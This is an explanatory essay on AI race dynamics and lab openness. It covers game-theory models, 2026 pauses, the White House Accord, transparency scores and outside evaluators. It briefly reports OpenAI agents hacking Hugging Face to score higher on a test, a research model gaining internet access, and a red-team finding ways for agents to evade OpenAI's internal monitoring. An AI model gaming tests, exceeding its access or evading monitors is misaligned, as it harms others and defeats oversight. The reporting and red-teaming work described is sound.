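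One careful lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety persuades its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

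### Seeing a rival slow down

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once and never react to each other. Real labs can watch their rivals and respond, so what they learn can make them more careful instead of less.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of a disaster that would end those profits. The firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, it will want to stop, but only if its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop, because each knows the other will follow. If they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

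Trust also matters. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop, they race to disaster even though both were willing to stop. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop at once or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause development and start again. The danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady speed. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as firms can develop AI, and both firms' profits grow by 4% a month at full speed but 2% if they slow to the speed of safety research. Both firms are then better off slowing down if racing carries a risk of catastrophe of more than about 2% a month.

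Firms don't always keep to the slower pace, even when doing so would leave them all better off. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which either racing or pacing can last, since each firm does best by doing what the other does. At higher levels of risk, racing can't last. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, mainly because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other in time.

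Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Labs sometimes keep a finished model to themselves for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so rivals may find out late. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay, if they are allowed to report what they see.

### A race in the laboratory

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models playing a simple race game with 340 people from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate payoff. After at least five rounds, the race ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead wins a prize of 100. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability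 that rises with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

At a maximum of 60%, a player who makes the same choice in all nine rounds of a race can expect these payoffs:

| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | 49 | 27 |

The best reply is to copy the rival, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Of the factors Pham and colleagues examined, the opponent's previous move best predicted whether a person would make an unsafe choice. People responded less to the risk itself than to their opponents. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in unsafe choices between groups facing a 60% risk and a 90% risk, whereas a theoretical model predicted a drop from 98% to 2%.

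People made unsafe choices 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model tended to play in a few typical ways, while people's play varied much more.

This is weak evidence about what AI agents would do in a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Also, only the winner faced the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's haste endangers everybody.

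### What the labs did in 2026

Lab leaders describe a situation much like the one in the models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report later that year concluded that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. In July, employees of several labs published a letter calling for tools to pace the development of AI. Amodei signed it, and Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed the letter.

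OpenAI paused some of its work several times, but only after things had gone wrong. Its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

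A company whose agents attack other businesses faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it can benefit from a short pause even during a race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, rather than one-off decisions to slow down.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals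 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Under Gan's formulas, a lab that stopped all capability research for the first six weeks of an 18-month takeoff would finish only about 17 days late, because it would restart with more chips. Anthropic has stopped much less than that, since its smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals haven't stopped at all.

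The delay still counts against the simplest race models, in which no lab slows down alone. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's later model better, because in that model a leader can gain by pausing while its rivals catch up, and Anthropic was leading on at least one widely used index. But we can't tell from one short delay whether Anthropic hoped to gain in this way, had sincerely changed its priorities, or wanted to look responsible less than two weeks after going public.

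Critics doubt that the labs want to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Other critics worry that regulation would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

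If a company thinks AGI is coming whatever it does, it may want to win the race and also want a rule that slows everyone down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this as one explanation for lab leaders who warn about AI while investing heavily in it. Such leaders can be sincere, and a good test would be whether they support a specific, enforceable limit that would cost them money.

### Limits on speed

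A common rule needs something outsiders can measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when labs develop AI above a specified capability level, and suggests the United States may do well to start with its own companies. Amodei's essay calls for a law that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

OpenAI proposed on the same day that labs should agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when they can show their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that researchers use to forecast the benefits of scaling. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally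 likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures a few days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs would also still race under a perplexity limit, but they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

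A limit on American labs alone could let China take the lead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". If a rule stretched an American takeoff from 18 months to 69, a Chinese lab not bound by it would have an extra 51 months to catch up. A shorter delay may still leave American labs ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts China at most 6–12 months behind, though the lead in public models appears to be only about three months. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese labs without their agreement.

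### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred safety checks to limits on the speed of AI development. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

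The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the safety teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

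The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't remove the reasons to race. It could still make the race safer. If every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also race harder, which would undo part of the benefit.

That last result is probably exaggerated. The labs in Gan's model respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers, because the model ignores the income from serving them. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't do this for long, since they need the revenue. The model also leaves out that audits might make it easier for labs to slow down together, by giving each lab reliable information about the others' unreleased models. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

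### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data, so a lab can win business by preventing such failures. Suppose a company with sales of $50 billion a year has a 2% chance of a failure that would drive away a fifth of its customers. On average, it would lose $200 million of annual sales, a good reason to pay for more testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident, and that safety work is often hard to tell from ordinary product improvements.

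Labs also compete for staff. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people, and he calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that a lab could set a good example from second place without speeding up the race.

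Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of going first can make firms release AI too early, but that competition can also make them wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, as those of today's frontier labs are.

These rewards work best for failures that customers can see and survive. Shareholders can lose no more than their company's value, however much everyone else loses. If a company worth $1.5 trillion faced a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it, its owners' expected loss would be $15 billion, and they would have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. If the same catastrophe wiped out one year of the world's economic output, the world's expected loss would be $1 trillion.

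## When do laboratories publish, and when do they keep results secret?

A lab that hopes to build human-level machine intelligence first has a reason to hide its methods, but it can also gain by publishing them. Ten years ago the leading AI companies regularly presented their newest work at conferences. They now publish long accounts of what their best models can do but say little about how they built them. Competition explains much of the change. Labs also worry about misuse, and the two reasons are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision.

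### What a lab can open

A lab can publish a paper explaining a method, the code that implements it, the trained model's weights or the training data. It can also publish what it knows about the model's dangers, or let outsiders inspect the model privately. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as a set of separate choices, each a matter of degree. Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), also asks which parts of AI research should be open and which closed.

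A hospital that has a model's weights can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. But a scientist who wants to know why the model works also needs the data and the code, to repeat the training with one change and compare the results. Mozilla checked 16 notable open-weight releases in August 2026, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released the weights, data and training code of a model it trained on public supercomputers.

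Even open weights are hard to use if the model is very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use it will have to pay somebody who owns such chips.

### Reasons to publish

Researchers like to work for companies that let them publish, because their papers show other employers what they can do. Bostrom thinks this is especially true of the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. A company that cares only about hiring them therefore has a reason to publish, and it can still patent the results.

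A company can also profit from an idea that others are free to copy if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other companies may copy the technique, but the inventor can still use it to dig up its own ore.

Free AI models can work in the same way. Suppose a social media company spends $5 billion a year running its own model. It publishes the weights, and outside engineers find a way to run the model 10% more cheaply, which saves the company $500 million a year. Publishing is a good deal if the company earns its money from advertising. But if it could earn $2 billion a year by selling access to the model, and publishing would destroy that business, it should keep the weights private.

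Publishing can also set a standard. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He argued that if most developers used Meta's Llama models, other companies would make tools and chips that worked well with them. He also pointed out that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models.

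Labs that are behind lose less by publishing. Few customers will pay a high price for the fifth-best model, but many may try it if it is free, and the lab may gain attention, new staff and useful corrections. Bostrom adds that companies do research partly to keep up, since working on a problem makes it easier to understand others' discoveries. Copying also takes time, so even a lab that publishes immediately may have a few months without competition.

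### Reasons to keep quiet

Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which became a threat to Google's search business. A paper on a new training method could be just as useful to a competitor today.

Misuse is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold most papers. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close a criminal's account. Once it publishes the weights, it can't get them back, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Labs also need to keep some details of their computer systems private to protect unpublished weights from theft.

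A company that publishes a full list of its training data sources may give authors evidence for a lawsuit against it. Such lawsuits can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors whose books it had used.

### The 2016 email

OpenAI's founders discussed these motives within a month of announcing the charity. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI wouldn't magically solve the safety problem and might make the world less safe, and he recommended the essay *Should AI Be Open?*. The exchange is among the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

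Sutskever summarised the essay's argument in an email the same day. He wrote that if AI became much more capable very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it possible for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science.

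He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its 2024 post about Musk but left out the part in brackets.

This email gives a self-interested reason for openness and a safety reason for secrecy, though people often assume that labs are open out of idealism and secretive out of greed. OpenAI had no investors or products at the time, so the founders can't have invented the safety argument later to excuse a commercial decision. But recruits and donors heard a simpler case for openness. A few weeks earlier, Musk had said in an interview that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

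### How the leading labs closed

OpenAI first held back a model for safety reasons in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

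Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but the graduates' copy shows that secrecy could not delay others for long when training was cheap.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its main sources of text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, and left out the hardware, compute and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge when the report came out that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. In 2025 OpenAI again released some open-weight models, but it did not release the weights of its best ones.

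Google DeepMind has become more selective about which papers it publishes. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays a 2025 Financial Times report that managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others. The restrictions covered sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Managers also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' models because they didn't want to seem hostile.

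According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists for its account of the restrictions. People who have left over a policy may describe it one-sidedly, but DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, though it said it still shared a lot of research. The change followed DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, after which teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams.

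Meta went from open to closed and then partly back. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, and offered outside access only to selected partners, making it even less accessible than competitors' paid models (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) suggested that the real reason for withholding the weights was commercial, since a company that publishes its innovations gives up an advantage to competitors trying to catch up.

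In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a stronger model, available through Meta's paid service. Within days the company released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called by far the strongest open model made in America. Meta now sells its best model and gives away a weaker one, which fits the commercial explanation well, since free weights cost Meta more once it has a model to sell.

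### Measuring what companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI companies every year on 100 questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four concern the data, compute and labour used to build the model, and the rest concern the model itself and how people use it. The researchers ask each company for a report, score it, and let the company reply. If a company doesn't send a report, the researchers collect the public information themselves.

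*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Weights of its main model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | Open |
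| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open |
| xAI | 14 | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed |

The fall in the average score overstates how much less transparent companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new questions and made some old ones harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so including them accounts for about half of the 17-point fall.

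Some companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report when researchers contacted them fell from 74% to 30% in a year. This drop also makes the scores harder to compare, because companies that write their own reports usually score higher.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the models' effects. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information such as the model's size and design. None adequately disclosed whether the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from test questions that were in the training data.

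Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends more on each company's priorities than on incentives across the industry. But the scores suggest that it also depends on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, compute and labour. People using a free chatbot rarely ask where the data came from, but a bank that buys a model may need to know in order to satisfy its own lawyers and regulators.

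The index measures disclosure, not the value of what a company discloses. A company that describes an ordinary model thoroughly could score higher than one that publishes a single brilliant paper. Studies of published research, meanwhile, leave out whatever companies keep secret. One such study, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), compared about 9,250 papers that had accompanying code. It found that teams with both university and company authors followed company practices more closely than purely academic teams did, and had more success with their papers and code.

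### Why Chinese labs give weights away

By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until October 2026. Chinese labs have commercial reasons to release weights. Foreign companies may not want to send their data to a server in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. American export controls also make it harder for Chinese labs to get enough chips to serve customers worldwide, but if the labs publish the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the models on their own chips.

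Alibaba owns a cloud business, so it can earn money when people rent its computers to run its free models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons for publishing in a 2024 interview. He said that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology moves fast, and that a company loses little by publishing and attracts talent by doing so.

These reasons weaken as a lab catches up and finds customers. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said the model could compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models while releasing many others, so this isn't a complete change of policy. The launch suggests that Alibaba, like Meta, gives away models when it doesn't expect to earn more by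 selling them.

The Chinese government may also limit what labs can release. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft doesn't cover access through websites or apps, exempts technology that is already public, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

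Officials could still refuse the simpler licence for a model they thought too valuable or too dangerous. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the government prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Outsiders will learn more about the government's intentions when a leading Chinese lab next wants to publish its best model.

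### Do open models use up the money for research?

Frontier labs fund research partly with revenue from existing models. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, labs have to cut their prices. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60% as much.

Suppose a lab has $10 billion in sales and spends $4 billion on serving customers, which leaves $6 billion for research. An open model then forces it to cut prices by 20%. If it sells the same amount, it takes in $8 billion and has $4 billion left for research. To get back to $6 billion, it has to sell 50% more, which would bring in $12 billion and raise the cost of serving customers to $6 billion.

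Economists have long worried that although free inventions spread quickly, inventors who can't profit from their ideas may invest less in new ones. Bostrom distinguishes a rule that forces every company to be open, which could reduce investment across the industry, from one funder's decision to give its own work away, which would usually speed up progress. But he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which even inventions given away can displace so much private research that growth slows.

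Tunguz expects competition from open models to speed up research. OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, and Moonshot released a new network design with Kimi that other labs can study. Labs also have to make better models when their last ones don't earn money for long. But Tunguz invests in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap models.

Sales figures don't yet show that open models are taking much revenue from the leading labs. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when several strong open models were available. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn, but it may have lost customers to Anthropic rather than to open models. Researchers could learn more by checking whether prices fall faster for tasks a new open model does well than for those it does badly.

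### Credit for a famous proof

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who discovered something. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem together but hadn't published their work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says those prompts couldn't have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of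 Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) describe the dispute.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that the equations can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The result shows that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a serious research programme of their own, but not that OpenAI borrowed from it.

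A proof checker can confirm that OpenAI's proof is correct but can't show where the idea came from. Dated records of the instructions OpenAI's staff gave the agents, and of what the staff had heard by then, would be much better evidence of its origin. An independent mathematician could examine these records without publishing the company's methods.

Mathematicians usually discuss unfinished work freely because colleagues remember who had an idea first. They may become more careful if a listener can have thousands of AI agents working on the idea that day. Mathematicians who use an AI lab's tools also have to trust a possible competitor with their notes.

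### What staff may say

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

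Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator about a real danger, and a company might enforce the rule honestly and still frighten its other staff. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rule and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

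When they joined Google DeepMind, many London employees signed a broad promise not to disparage the company, according to a Washington Post report relayed by InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026). Some of them say it stops them from telling the public about possible harms from AI. Dozens of employees discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with the policy.

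Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. It isn't clear that Google could enforce the restriction in court, but an employee who can't afford a court case may stay silent anyway.

### What outside evaluators can see

A lab that won't publish its methods can still show them to evaluators who promise to keep them confidential. For a risk report in May 2026, METR sent questionnaires to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra (2026), who worked on the report, explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that an AI would pursue goals its makers didn't intend. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all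 four companies said they didn't use designs that allow this. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process and then follow up on anything surprising.

Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers before METR received them. The companies could also remove information from the published report. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. When they could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points that the small group had missed.

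Evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff now have access much like that of employees. The company compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

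An earlier test shows why access matters. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its staff's AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, a gap that would have been difficult to discover from a product announcement or a public test. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

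The companies still choose their evaluators and decide how much to show them. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will refuse access for the next one. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would reduce this pressure, as such laws do for bank examiners.

### Showing everything to competitors

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), which Cotra discusses, proposes much more radical openness. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and researchers everywhere could see almost everything that any AI researcher could see, including training code, network designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Nobody, including the developers, could look directly at the weights, and customers' data would remain private.

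Cotra thinks this would make AI much easier to govern. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which information would matter. Competitors, who understand the technology best and have a good reason to watch each other, could point out dangerous work as it happened. It would also be much harder for a company to train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners, which would be a serious danger if governments and armies relied on the model.

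She admits that the plan would require large sacrifices. Companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Investors would also have less reason to pay for research that every competitor could use at once. Supporters might welcome this, since they want development to slow down.

Bostrom argues that openness can shrink the leading lab's lead and leave it too little time to make its AI safe. Suppose a lab is eight months ahead and needs six months for safety work. It can do that work and still finish first, but if open research has cut its lead to three months, a less careful competitor can overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the AI slower or less capable. Bostrom therefore favours outside supervision and openness about safety methods and goals, but is wary of publishing everything that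 makes AI more capable.

In Gan's model, by contrast, labs stop racing if they share every finding immediately, because none can gain a head start. Bostrom worries that a lab could use what others have shared and then rush through the last step alone. *Plan A* proposes joint rules and constant inspection to prevent this. A country or company that hid a large data centre from the inspectors could still use everyone else's research while keeping its own results secret.

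Labs could usefully share safety test results and accident reports without revealing how to train a better model. Competitors would learn which precautions had failed, and the lab that reported the failure would suffer little beyond some embarrassment.

### Safety or commerce?

Labs usually give both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and for a powerful new training method both may be sincere. Cases where the two reasons lead to different decisions are more informative. A way to run chatbots more cheaply is worth a lot to competitors but would hardly help a terrorist, so if a lab keeps it secret, the reason is probably commercial. A prompt that makes old open models give instructions for building a weapon has little commercial value, so safety would be the better explanation for withholding it.

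DeepMind's reported refusal to publish unflattering comparisons between Gemini and other models fits the commercial explanation, since withholding them makes nobody safer. Many of the gaps in the transparency index also seem to exist for commercial or legal reasons, because information about where training data came from, or how many people use a model for medical advice, would seldom help anyone do harm.

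Safety explains some restrictions on access better than commercial motives do. In November 2026 OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Turning away customers loses revenue, at least in the short term. But the company also has a commercial interest in safety, because a serious attack using its model could lead to lawsuits and new regulation.

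The best evidence of why labs withhold results would be their own records. If managers had to write down why they delayed or blocked each paper, an evaluator could count the reasons and check whether they fit the papers' contents. An evaluator could also check whether labs publish the details of old models after open ones have overtaken them. By then the details could hardly help a competitor or a criminal, so a lab that still kept them secret would probably be doing so out of habit or fear of lawsuits.
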